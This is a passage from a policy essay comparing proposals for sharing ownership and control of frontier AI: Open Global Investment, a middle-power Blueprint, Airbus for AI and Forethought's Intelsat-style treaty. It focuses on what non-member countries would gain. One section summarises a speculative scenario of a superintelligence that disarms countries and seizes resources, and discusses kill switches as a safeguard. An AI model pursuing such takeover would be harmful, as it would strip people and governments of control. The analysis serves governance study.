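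However, the fund could not count on a regular income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay no dividends. The country would have to sell shares to pay for schools or pensions, and would then have a smaller share of any later gains.

Buying shares would not give a country the model weights, or even guaranteed access to the model. Under OGI, the company decides who can buy access, at what price and on what conditions, and the host government can forbid a sale. The country's hospitals, for example, would have to buy access like any other customer.

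With 0.07 percent of the shares, the fund would also have no real say over when the company released a model. The country might have more influence as a regulator, because it could bar the company from doing business there unless the company obeyed local law. The country would pay nothing for that power, but a company might accept losing such a small market.

### Is OGI more inclusive than a government project?

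Bostrom compares OGI with three other models, and his judgements can be summarised as follows.

| Model | Who could share in ownership or control | Who pays | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Anyone able to buy shares, plus the host government as regulator | Mainly private investors and existing state funds | Investors must trust the host government |
| National "Manhattan Project" | One country | Its government | AI companies would resist, and rivals would have more reason to race |
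| CERN for AGI | Participating governments | Those governments | Slow to set up, and exposed to spying by staff from many countries |
| Intelsat for AGI | Participating governments, roughly in proportion to investment | Those governments | A slow treaty negotiation and a large bill |

An American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. To compare it with OGI, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if Americans shared the project equally and nobody else had a share. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. By this measure, OGI is slightly less unequal, though both figures are close to the maximum.

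The practical case for OGI seems stronger. Companies and stock markets already exist, so investors would not have to wait for a treaty. OGI also avoids the problem that led MAGIC to limit who can take part in its research, since a foreign fund can own shares without sending anyone into the laboratory.

But Bostrom draws these two advantages from different versions of the model. Today's companies can raise money from abroad immediately, but they lack the widely spread voting rights and protection from seizure that would make OGI inclusive. Adding these would require new laws, promises from the host government and perhaps treaties, which could take as long to negotiate as some of the alternatives to OGI.

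Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat-style project, in which states would hold equity under a treaty, has some advantages for outsiders. They may regard a collaboration between governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. They might also pay less tax to the host, because a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. A project run by the United Nations could be more inclusive than any of these models, but he doubts that powerful states would fund it or that it could keep up with private companies.

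### Countries that cannot afford many shares

Giving everyone in a country of 100 million people a $1,000 stake would cost $100 billion, which few poor governments could afford. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but suggests they might have even less under realistic alternatives such as a national project or a company with a few private owners.

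That reply is weaker against designs that would give poor countries something without requiring payment. O'Keefe's coalition, for example, would oblige the states that gain most from AI to support programmes for others. Under OGI, a country gets a share of the profits only if it has money to invest or somebody invests on its behalf.

Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations or even a fund controlled by the United Nations could buy shares for people who cannot. Anthropic has begun something similar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the total, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the initial price. The seven co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. However, a poor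 country has no claim on this money and would have to rely on the donors' choices.

Bostrom also considers whether AGI might produce so much wealth that nobody would need to own shares. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away a thousandth of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because it would do little to reassure a government worried about being left behind. A stake the government already owned might reassure it more.

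### Seizure, regulation and screening

Foreign shareholders have to trust the host government, especially if the company becomes extremely rich or vital to national security. Bostrom argues that American property law protects them better than a treaty would. The Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other countries without a remedy in American courts.

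One of his examples of a broken treaty also shows the limits of compensation. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and seized the land less than ten years later. It took until 1980 for the Supreme Court to rule that the Sioux were owed compensation, and they have refused the money because they want the land. A country that had bought AI shares for influence might likewise not accept money as a substitute. The American government can also freeze foreign assets in a security crisis, and this risk is greatest for countries on bad terms with Washington.

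Bostrom therefore proposes additional protections. Influential Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys that kept the data centres running. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed signals from at least four of them, it would take six countries withholding their signals to stop the machines. This would give some foreign countries real power, and the host might reject the idea for that reason. Bostrom also does not say how to choose these countries.

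Regulation is harder to guard against, because OGI deliberately leaves the host free to block unsafe products or stop development. Bostrom sees an advantage in requiring both the company and the host government to agree before a project goes ahead, but a country with a small stake controls neither. The United States might also restrict sales of advanced AI abroad. Bostrom accepts that this could drive a rival to build its own even if it owned American shares, and claims only that the shares might make it race a little less hard.

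Investors already face some of this risk. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

The host can also keep foreign investors out. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreigners from taking control of a company, and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. Rules for defence contractors can cap foreign ownership or limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom says that investors from countries with strained relations with the United States might need special waivers. His proposal gives the American government no particular reason to grant them.

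Such screening probably won't affect a fund that holds 0.07 percent of a company. Larger stakes are more likely to prompt an investigation, so a foreign government may find it hardest to invest when it tries to buy enough shares to gain influence.

### Anthropic's shares and who controls the votes

In one respect, events since 2025 have moved towards OGI. When Bostrom wrote the paper, Anthropic was private, and small investors could own part of it only indirectly, through listed companies that had invested in it. In November 2026 it went public, offering 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of these, and the company sold the rest. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors (Revell,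 *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

Control is another matter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before going public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Share in the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
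| F | A company of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Class F is a single share that carries more than half of the general vote, so the fund in the example could lose a vote even if every other Class A shareholder sided with it. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

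Being a large shareholder would not necessarily help either. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes. They may have influence as suppliers or customers, but a small country is unlikely to have much to offer as either.

This weakens Bostrom's argument about inequality, which covers influence as well as profits. If the 49.9 percent of general votes outside the founders' share were distributed in the same way as share ownership worldwide, the Gini coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for the American national project that Bostrom criticises. The founders are also a much smaller group than the American electorate.

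There may be good reasons for this arrangement. Bostrom suggests special share classes to protect a company's original mission, and a safety-minded company might not want profit-seeking investors to outvote its founders. But he adds that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, and Anthropic has done this only with profits.

Public shareholders could gain some influence later. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the number of co-founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. But the trust's power to elect most of the board does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. A foreign government that wanted a say in whether a model is released would still have to persuade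 the trustees or the American government.

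## The Blueprint for countries outside the United States and China

Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries outside the United States and China with real AI capabilities build frontier models together. A government that owned Anthropic shares would still depend on decisions made in the United States. The 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who works in Quebec, and Holger Hoos, who also wants Europe to found an AI laboratory by treaty.

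In the Blueprint, the members would be the "bridge powers", and the United States and China would be non-members. This reverses the usual arrangement, as in Belfield's partnership, where Washington chooses its allies and makes the decisions.

The term also leaves out countries with few AI researchers and little computing power. The Blueprint sets no threshold and lists no members, so it is unclear whether Chile or Kenya would qualify.

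### The case for pooling, in 2025 figures

According to Abecassis and colleagues, American clusters held the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The United States therefore had nearly fourteen times as much computing power as those six countries.

Pooling helps because training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Members would share the cost of training, and each would pay for its own use.

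The Blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The projection simply extends past growth of 2.4 times a year, and the Blueprint warns readers to treat it with caution. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A laboratory also needs many experiments and several large runs, so its annual budget would be higher than the cost of one run.

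Some of the 2025 figures are already out of date. The newer figures below come from *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published by Brookings, an American think tank.

| | 2025 figure in the Blueprint | 2026 figure from Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| American spending | More than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 | More than $700 billion by five companies in 2026, much of it for AI |
| EU gigafactories | Five, delivering chips by 2027 | Up to seven, the first opening around mid-2028 |
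| European money | More than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing | Up to €10 billion of public money for gigafactories, plus at least €20 billion hoped for from private investors |

The delay matters because Abecassis and colleagues counted on at least 100,000 specialised chips in each gigafactory, or half a million in all. They do not think the partnership has to match American spending, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier with less money. But they expect the partnership to need much more investment to keep up.

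### Founding members and research partners

The Blueprint covers participation in a few lines. Under its "flexible participation models", participants could have roles ranging from founding member to research partner. These models would allow wider cooperation while protecting core members' "strategic autonomy" and taking account of security risks.

The Blueprint gives no procedure for joining after the founding. It does not specify how a government would apply, who would vote or what the government would have to pay, and it provides no observer seat. By contrast, the European institution proposed in "CERN for AI" has two tiers of membership and a system of champions for applicants.

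The position of research partners is also unclear. They could be states, universities or companies. Members might regularly share research findings with one another, but the text does not specify whether research partners would receive them, let alone the model.

Abecassis and colleagues say they want to avoid "preempting the sovereign choices of founding members", which is a fair reason to leave out voting thresholds and fees. Governments that put billions into a project will write their own rules, and a short memo meant to persuade them could lose support by getting into those details too early.

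The Blueprint offers no principle on accession. Deference to the founders is a weak reason for this omission, because the Blueprint takes positions on plenty of other choices that founders might consider their own. It recommends a few core facilities, quick decisions by appointed leaders, and as little reliance as possible on computing power in non-member states. It could also have recommended that founders publish entry criteria, or that they commit early to open membership as Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Without such a principle, the terms for newcomers depend entirely on member governments, which may prefer to keep the advantages to themselves.

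### Two ways to share the licences

The founders would also decide how to distribute the finished models. They could license them, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these methods. The Blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. Members could share the rights equally, or each could receive benefits in proportion to its contribution.

Suppose Canada contributed $9 billion and Portugal $1 billion, and customers elsewhere paid $2 billion a year for licences. These figures are invented because the Blueprint does not estimate licence income.

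| | Equal rights | Rights scaled to contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's yearly income | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Portugal's yearly income | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Time for Canada to recover its money | 9 years | 5 years |
| Time for Portugal to recover its money | 1 year | 5 years |

Equal rights are better for Portugal, but they could make it harder for the next small country to join. If Chile joined with another $1 billion and licence income stayed the same, Canada's income would fall by a third under equal rights but by only 9 percent under scaled rights. Chile would earn $667 million a year under equal rights and $182 million under scaled rights. A small applicant might therefore do better to accept scaled rights if that made existing members more willing to admit it.

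Scaling could also apply to use of the model. Portugal might get a limited number of licences, or wait longer for each new version. The economic reason for this is weaker, because each country would pay to run the model for its own users. Unlimited use by Portuguese hospitals would cost Canada almost nothing. Canada might still insist on a limit to give other members a reason to pay more.

Members could contribute computing power, data or staff as well as money. This would help a country with a small budget and good medical records, for example. But somebody would have to put a dollar value on those records, and the Blueprint offers no method for doing so.

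### A global public good, or an advantage for members?

According to Abecassis and colleagues, the partnership would strengthen its members relative to both the frontier states and "non-participating countries". Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to models, stronger armed forces and more influence over international rules. Outsiders, including poor countries with no realistic chance of joining, would fall behind.

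The Blueprint also describes the partnership as a potential "global public good". It argues that the partnership could promote responsible AI beyond its membership by showing that countries can solve frontier technical problems together. Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be prevented from using. Published safety research would meet that definition, but a licensed model would not, because the partnership could refuse to sell a licence.

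In a note, the Blueprint adds that joint development should spread technology more widely than development by one country. A single state can decide to withhold a model, whereas members with different interests would find it harder to agree on a total ban. Portugal might want to license the model to Brazil, for instance, even if Canada had no interest in doing so. But joint development has this advantage only if a member can license the model by itself. If every export needed unanimous consent, each additional member would be another government able to block it.

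The most likely practical gain for a non-member is another supplier. A country that now chooses between American and Chinese models could ask the partnership for a better price or terms. Open release would give it much more, but the Blueprint predicts that security agencies will press for an end to open releases as models become more dangerous. The partnership's members would presumably face similar pressure.

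A non-member that had built data centres for foreign customers could not count on the partnership as a client. Non-members might also lose their best scientists to the partnership's laboratories. But the Blueprint places no obligations on countries that stay out. It contains no ban on training and no chip controls, and its members would be poorly placed to impose chip controls anyway, because they would be buying American chips themselves.

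### How much should latecomers worry?

Abecassis and colleagues warn that "latecomers to AI development" risk lasting weakness as computing power becomes concentrated, talent leaves and the leading states gain leverage. The shorter version says more bluntly that countries that wait "risk finding themselves permanently on the outside".

The warning is convincing for a country that plans to start its own frontier programme. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold each year, a two-year delay would make a leading training run nearly six times as expensive. The warning is less convincing for a country that wants to join an existing partnership, because it would share the cost with other members. Rising costs might even make those members more eager to admit it.

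Such a country would have more to fear from the lack of accession rules. It might have the money to join, but the founders could still reject it. The warning therefore gives governments a strong reason to join as founders, which is easiest for those rich enough to commit billions at short notice. A published route to membership would make waiting less risky, but it would weaken the pressure to act now.

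The Logic reports that Bengio thinks middle powers can still compete at the frontier and considers it a "huge mistake" to conclude that it is too late.

### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar alliance three months earlier, organised as a business. Its model is Airbus, the European aircraft maker that France and Germany created to compete with Boeing and that Britain and Spain later joined. Abecassis and colleagues adapted a table from *Airbus for AI* that compares ways to obtain frontier AI, and added their preferred option, a multinational partnership.

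Tan and colleagues name ten countries: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain. Other middle powers could also take part. Each country would choose at least one "national entity", such as the company Mistral in France or the public laboratory RIKEN in Japan. These entities would form a Public AI Company to train large models and sell access to them through one API. They would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines operate planes that Airbus builds.

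The Blueprint gives an outside country a better idea of what it would need to join. The country's national entity should have top-level political support and frontier ability in at least one part of AI development. A country that is good at testing models but has no large data centres might qualify.

The company would also start small, with two to four laboratories. Tan and colleagues think ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing power and without high-level political approval. Most of the ten countries would then have to join later, so the lack of a procedure for admitting them is even more noticeable here than in the Blueprint. Tan and colleagues advise choosing partners "carefully" but do not specify who would choose them. They rule out permanent national quotas for contributions, which should make it easier to give work to a newcomer.

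Countries that don't join the company would mostly be customers. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a summary of the proposal, describes a laboratory "for the rest of the world". The full text suggests that a national entity could operate as a public utility, required to offer everyone an affordable API. But each country would have its own regulator, so people in a non-member country might have no right to the service.

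In a later article, *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan advise middle powers to start with problems where mature data and technology already exist and each participant gains more from cooperating than it gives up. This is more cautious than racing to the frontier.

### The order that took two models offline

The best example so far of the dependence argument came in June 2026, when, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

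Abecassis and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that a frontier state could cut off access. Brookings mentions no exemption for allies. A Norwegian hospital that relied on one of the models would have lost it because of a decision Norway had no part in.

The episode is weaker evidence that a partnership would solve the problem. The suspension was temporary and affected only two models. The partnership would also need American chips, as the Blueprint concedes in its notes. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and will have the same dependence. Still, a company can switch off an API at once, whereas chips already in a data centre keep working after an export ban, so members would have time to look for alternatives.

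Non-members would gain less protection than members. They could switch to the partnership's model if the United States cut them off, but the partnership would guarantee access only to its members and could cut off non-members too.

### A narrower plan with an entry fee

Brookings accepts that middle powers need to cooperate but doubts that they should spend heavily on another general-purpose model when Chinese models close to the frontier are very cheap. It recommends a smaller goal, which is to concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the technology.

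The Blueprint would reply that free models come with licence restrictions and that developers may stop releasing them. A country could use free models now, but it would be risky to assume that developers will always give away their best models.

The Brookings plan is more specific about how countries would join. It proposes "contribution-for-access", under which countries and companies that bring money, technology, energy, data or markets receive corresponding rights. A small group would begin with Noetra, and Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries could join over time. Members would decide major allocations by supermajority, so no single country could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese firms, but would lose access if they stopped contributing.

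The Blueprint could also cost outsiders more. Coalition members would reserve part of their public purchasing for the coalition's AI and open their tenders to one another's firms. EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so a robotics company in a non-member country could lose important customers.

### What governments had done by December 2026

KAIST, a South Korean university with an author on the team, promoted the Blueprint in January 2026. Most of the joint initiatives that governments pursued that year did not involve building a model.

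Many middle powers joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. In June, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported new American plans for the initiative. By September, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter described membership as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a partnership of bridge powers. Reuters, which revealed the draft in August, could not determine whether the department would send it.

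The United States would therefore be an unusually powerful non-member. Brookings expects that the US might attach conditions to chip sales or use its security alliances to discourage a middle-power project. A country deciding whether to join would have to weigh the benefits of the partnership against possible damage to its relationship with the United States.

G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme on AI in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate.

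Some funders also see roles for middle powers that do not require a frontier model. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how these countries could use their place in the chip supply chain, evaluate models independently or verify agreements between the great powers. A country outside every joint project could still take on some of these roles.

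The Paris call of 9 November is the most open of these steps. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it alongside companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and others can still endorse it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bengio's organisation LawZero also signed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. Any country could use the repository without signing, so it is closer to a public good than a licensed model would be.

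The laboratory planned by the European Future AI Initiative comes closest to the Blueprint. Telecompaper reports that it is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. But all seven founders are in the EU, whereas the Blueprint was written for bridge powers everywhere. The initial funding of just over €1 billion is less than half what Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2027. If the laboratory tries to reach the frontier, it will probably need more contributors, which would give countries such as Canada and South Korea some bargaining power.

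## An "Intelsat for AGI": equity and benefits for countries outside

The Blueprint leaves the project's founders to decide what other countries will get. Forethought's plain-English draft treaty settles much of this in advance, and gives shares in the project even to countries that never join. It also gives the United States more than half of the equity, and votes are allocated by equity. Outside countries would know fairly well what the project owed them but could do little to enforce payment.

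### How the original Intelsat widened

Intelsat built the first global satellite communications network. In 1962 the US Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work on the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the US government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. American officials expected them to want one vote per country, and feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delays.

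Votes depended on use of the network, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European votes.

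The interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. Negotiations began in 1969, with observer countries present. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and created an assembly with one vote per country. These terms were much better for latecomers than those of 1964.

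Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, but outsiders have less reason to expect better terms later. In 1964 everyone thought the American lead in satellites would shrink, but Forethought concedes that an American lead in AGI might grow, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence. The permanent terms could come as late as five years after AGI, when the other countries might have very little bargaining power. The draft also contains no promise about who may take part in negotiating the permanent terms.

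Intelsat's benefits to poor countries did not last. It had to charge similar prices everywhere, so when competition lowered prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. But after the Cold War, the United States had less reason to use cheap satellite links to win other countries' support, and rich members stopped supporting the arrangement. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Founders, later members and two kinds of non-member

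| Position | Duties | Benefits | Frontier chips | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder: United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Invest in proportion to equity; train models above 10^27 FLOP only with approval and oversight | Profits; data centres on its territory; access to kill switches; part of the encrypted model weights | May buy them | 67 percent of equity between the nine |
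| Later member: any other country that buys equity | Invest; accept the same limit and the project's other rules | Profits in proportion to investment, and everything a non-member in good standing gets | May buy them | In proportion to equity |
| Non-member in good standing | No training above 10^27 FLOP without permission; no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | Part of the reserved equity; API access and AI products for sale; promises about sovereignty and new resources | Not among its benefits | Unclear |
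| Country not in good standing | None under the treaty | None, and no AI-related trade | No | None |

Forethought includes Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders because they already share intelligence with the United States. The other four founders host essential parts of the chip supply chain, although Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely. It calls the choice of founders "unjust to most of the world's population" but doubts that the United States would accept a broader group.

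A country that wanted to join later would have to buy some of the 23 percent of equity for sale. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that amount from the 90 percent of equity it does not reserve, one percentage point would cost about $11 billion. Chile could buy a tenth of a point for $1.1 billion. The project would sell the equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, so a country that waited might have to pay more.

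A poor country might also find no equity left to buy, because companies could purchase the same equity, without votes, and the draft reserves none of it for governments. The treaty would invite companies worth more than $1 trillion, which could easily outbid such a country.

Even a country that bought shares might not get a seat on the board of governors. The main text of the proposal limits the board to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, or $10 billion in the example. This could also exclude New Zealand, a founder, which would get far less than 1 percent if the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent according to the size of their economies.

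### Who may buy chips

The draft treaty allows members to buy "frontier chips (e.g. H100s or better)" but gives non-members in good standing no such right. A non-member could therefore obey the training limit, attack nobody and still be unable to buy Nvidia's H100.

This is harsher than Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would let any state that met its safety standards buy the best chips. Like MAGIC's export controls, it would affect much more than frontier training. Hospitals and universities would have to rent computing power abroad or use the project's API. Forethought's summary describes this API access as cheap, but the treaty guarantees only that a country may buy access to models the project has chosen to make available, and does not mention the price.

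The cheapest way to obtain chips might be to become a member by buying a token share. The draft specifies no minimum purchase, but it refers to "necessary investment", so the project would presumably set one.

Membership may not guarantee chips either. In explaining why the United States would join, Forethought suggests that suppliers might promise to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project. Suppliers would then be barred from selling those chips to a member such as Chile, even though it had the right to buy them. Forethought also suggests asking non-members to stop supplying countries not in good standing. The treaty does not include that duty, which could matter a great deal to a non-member that makes chip components.

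### Why give anything to countries that stay out?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a joint AGI project might end up governing non-member countries. The project's governing board would decide whose instructions AGI followed. If AGI then improved itself quickly, the board would control a superintelligence that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and take over resources in space. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but does not think anyone can rule it out.

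A government that expected this would have even more reason to steal the model weights or attack the project. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to receive large benefits and "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty. Under the draft treaty, members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and would agree to give others a fair share of newly valuable resources, which might include minerals in space or fuel for fusion power from the oceans.

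Such promises are least dependable in the scenario that makes them necessary, because a project able to disarm the world could also ignore its treaties. The best protection in Forethought's proposal is a kill switch that would let the leaders of any founding country shut down the data centres. Kenya would not have this switch, so it would have to hope that the government of a founding country, such as the Netherlands, would stop the world's most valuable project for Kenya's sake.

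Forethought doesn't propose giving everyone a vote, partly because it thinks the United States would probably refuse and might build AGI alone instead. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a dictator. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by roughly ten.

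The argument from numbers explains why nine democracies are better than one dictator, but it gives the other 90 percent of the world's people little reason to accept having no say, since what matters to them is whether the project includes their country.

Forethought also worries that worldwide voting would make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. The second figure is much lower, but it is still concerning because those countries would be in charge.

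### What the reserved equity is worth

The project would reserve 10 percent of its equity for countries in good standing. It would divide half of this equally among countries and half according to population.

For example, suppose that all 184 UN members outside the nine founders are in good standing and that only they share the reserved equity. These countries have about 7.2 billion people, including about 1.45 billion in India and about 10,000 in the Pacific state of Tuvalu.

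Each country gets 5 ÷ 184, or 0.027 percent, from the equal half. India gets 5 × 1.45 ÷ 7.2, or 1.007 percent, from the other half, while Tuvalu gets less than a hundred-thousandth of a percent. The table also assumes that the project makes a $1 trillion profit in a year and pays out all of it.

| | India | Tuvalu | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all equity | 1.03 percent | 0.027 percent | 52 percent |
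| Yearly payment | $10.3 billion | $272 million | $520 billion |
| Payment per person | $7 | $27,000 | $1,500 |

The United States would have to invest for its share, whereas India and Tuvalu would pay nothing. Even so, the payment that would transform life in Tuvalu would barely be noticeable in India, since $7 is about a third of what one month of ChatGPT Plus cost in January 2025.

This is partly because the project would divide half the equity equally among countries. Forethought rejects one vote per country because it would give people in small states far more power than Americans, in a way that "seems arbitrary and very non-democratic". Equal payments to each country would similarly give small states far more money per person. If the project instead divided the whole 10 percent by population, India would get about 2 percent, worth $14 per person, and Tuvalu would get about $140,000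 in total. Equal payments might still help persuade many small governments to support the treaty.

The draft can also be read as giving founders and later members a share of the reserved equity, because members receive everything that non-members in good standing do. If all 193 UN members and 8 billion people split it, India's share would fall to 0.93 percent and Tuvalu's to 0.026 percent.

The yearly payments are the least certain part of the calculation. The treaty entitles non-members to a fraction of the profits, but the project doesn't have to pay out profits in any particular year and could spend them all on the next training run. Anthropic similarly plans to pay no dividends.

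Still, Forethought's proposal is a much better offer for a poor country than Open Global Investment, under which it would have to buy shares or depend on a donor. A country of a million people would own about 0.028 percent of Forethought's project without spending anything.

### How the votes add up

With 52 percent of the equity, the United States could make any ordinary decision by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes (66.7 percent). The founders together hold 67 percent, so they could make these decisions on their own.

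Even if governments bought all the equity on sale, the other countries together could have at most 33 percent. If they all voted the same way, they would still be a third of a percentage point short of blocking the founders. They would need the support of at least one founder, and any founder holding more than a third of a point would be enough. This could give the smaller founders unusual influence.

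This is the best case for the outsiders. Companies do not get votes, and some shares may be unsold. The treaty doesn't specify whether equity without votes counts toward the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. If it is excluded, the United States may not need the other founders' votes either.

| Equity with votes | Total | American share of votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
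|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with governments owning the whole 23 percent | 100 | 52 percent | No |
| The founders' and the reserved equity | 77 | 67.5 percent | Yes |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6 percent | Yes |

In the second row, other governments could end American control of major decisions by buying slightly more than 1 percent of the equity, since 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. In the third row, they would have to buy more than 11 percent. A rule on counting votes could therefore matter more to them than the share price.

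If equity without votes did count toward the total, a major decision could need the support of nearly every founder. This would happen if no government were among the buyers and the reserved equity had no votes, because only 67 percent of the equity could then vote.

The main text of Forethought's proposal would also require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to consent to a major decision, a safeguard that the treaty omits. The United States would then need the consent of at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The treaty also omits the kill switches and the division of the encrypted weights among founders, both of which the main text includes to stop the United States from taking over the project.

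These omissions are probably accidental, but a government would be signing the treaty, not the explanation. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the current wording might let the United States rewrite the whole agreement alone.

Restoring the safeguard would protect only the founding countries. Forethought intends the United States to be in charge from day to day and other countries to influence a small number of decisions, because it thinks this is more likely to win American support and avoid bureaucracy. Countries outside the founding group would have even less influence, since they could not block any of the major decisions on their own.

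### Decisions about applicants and good standing

One voting rule favours applicants. The draft invites every country to join, and treats excluding a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules as a major decision. Opponents therefore need two-thirds of the votes to keep such a country out, as well as six founders if the safeguard applies, whereas admitting it does not require two-thirds.

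The rule on good standing is less clear, because the draft doesn't specify whether non-members start with it. Deciding "whether a non-member is in good standing or not" is also a major decision. If countries start in good standing, Brazil would keep its benefits unless two-thirds voted to remove them. If they don't, four founders could leave Brazil without benefits by refusing to approve its standing.

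The conditions are also open to dispute. A non-member must not have engaged in "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members. Suppose someone hacked an Australian data centre through computers in Brazil. The project would have to decide whether the Brazilian government was responsible, and Australia would have a vote while Brazil might not. Brazil would have no right to a hearing or an appeal. If the project ruled against it, Brazil would lose its equity, API access and AI trade together, because the draft has no smaller penalty.

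Several other points would need an answer before a government could accept the offer:

- **Votes for reserved equity.** The treaty bases votes on equity and denies them explicitly only to companies and individuals, which suggests that reserved equity does vote. But it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Forethought is also reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, and many of the countries sharing the reserved equity would be authoritarian.
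- **Lost equity.** When a country falls out of good standing, its part might go to the remaining countries or back to the project. Nor is there a procedure for getting it back.
- **Good standing for members.** The section on non-members refers at one point to "members that are in good standing". This looks like a slip, but it leaves some doubt about whether a paying member could lose its standing too.
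- **Leaving.** The draft has no withdrawal clause, so a later member cannot tell whether it would get its investment back.

There is no observer seat. A non-member would learn about a change to its obligations when the project chose to announce it.

### A training limit that Anthropic's models barely approach

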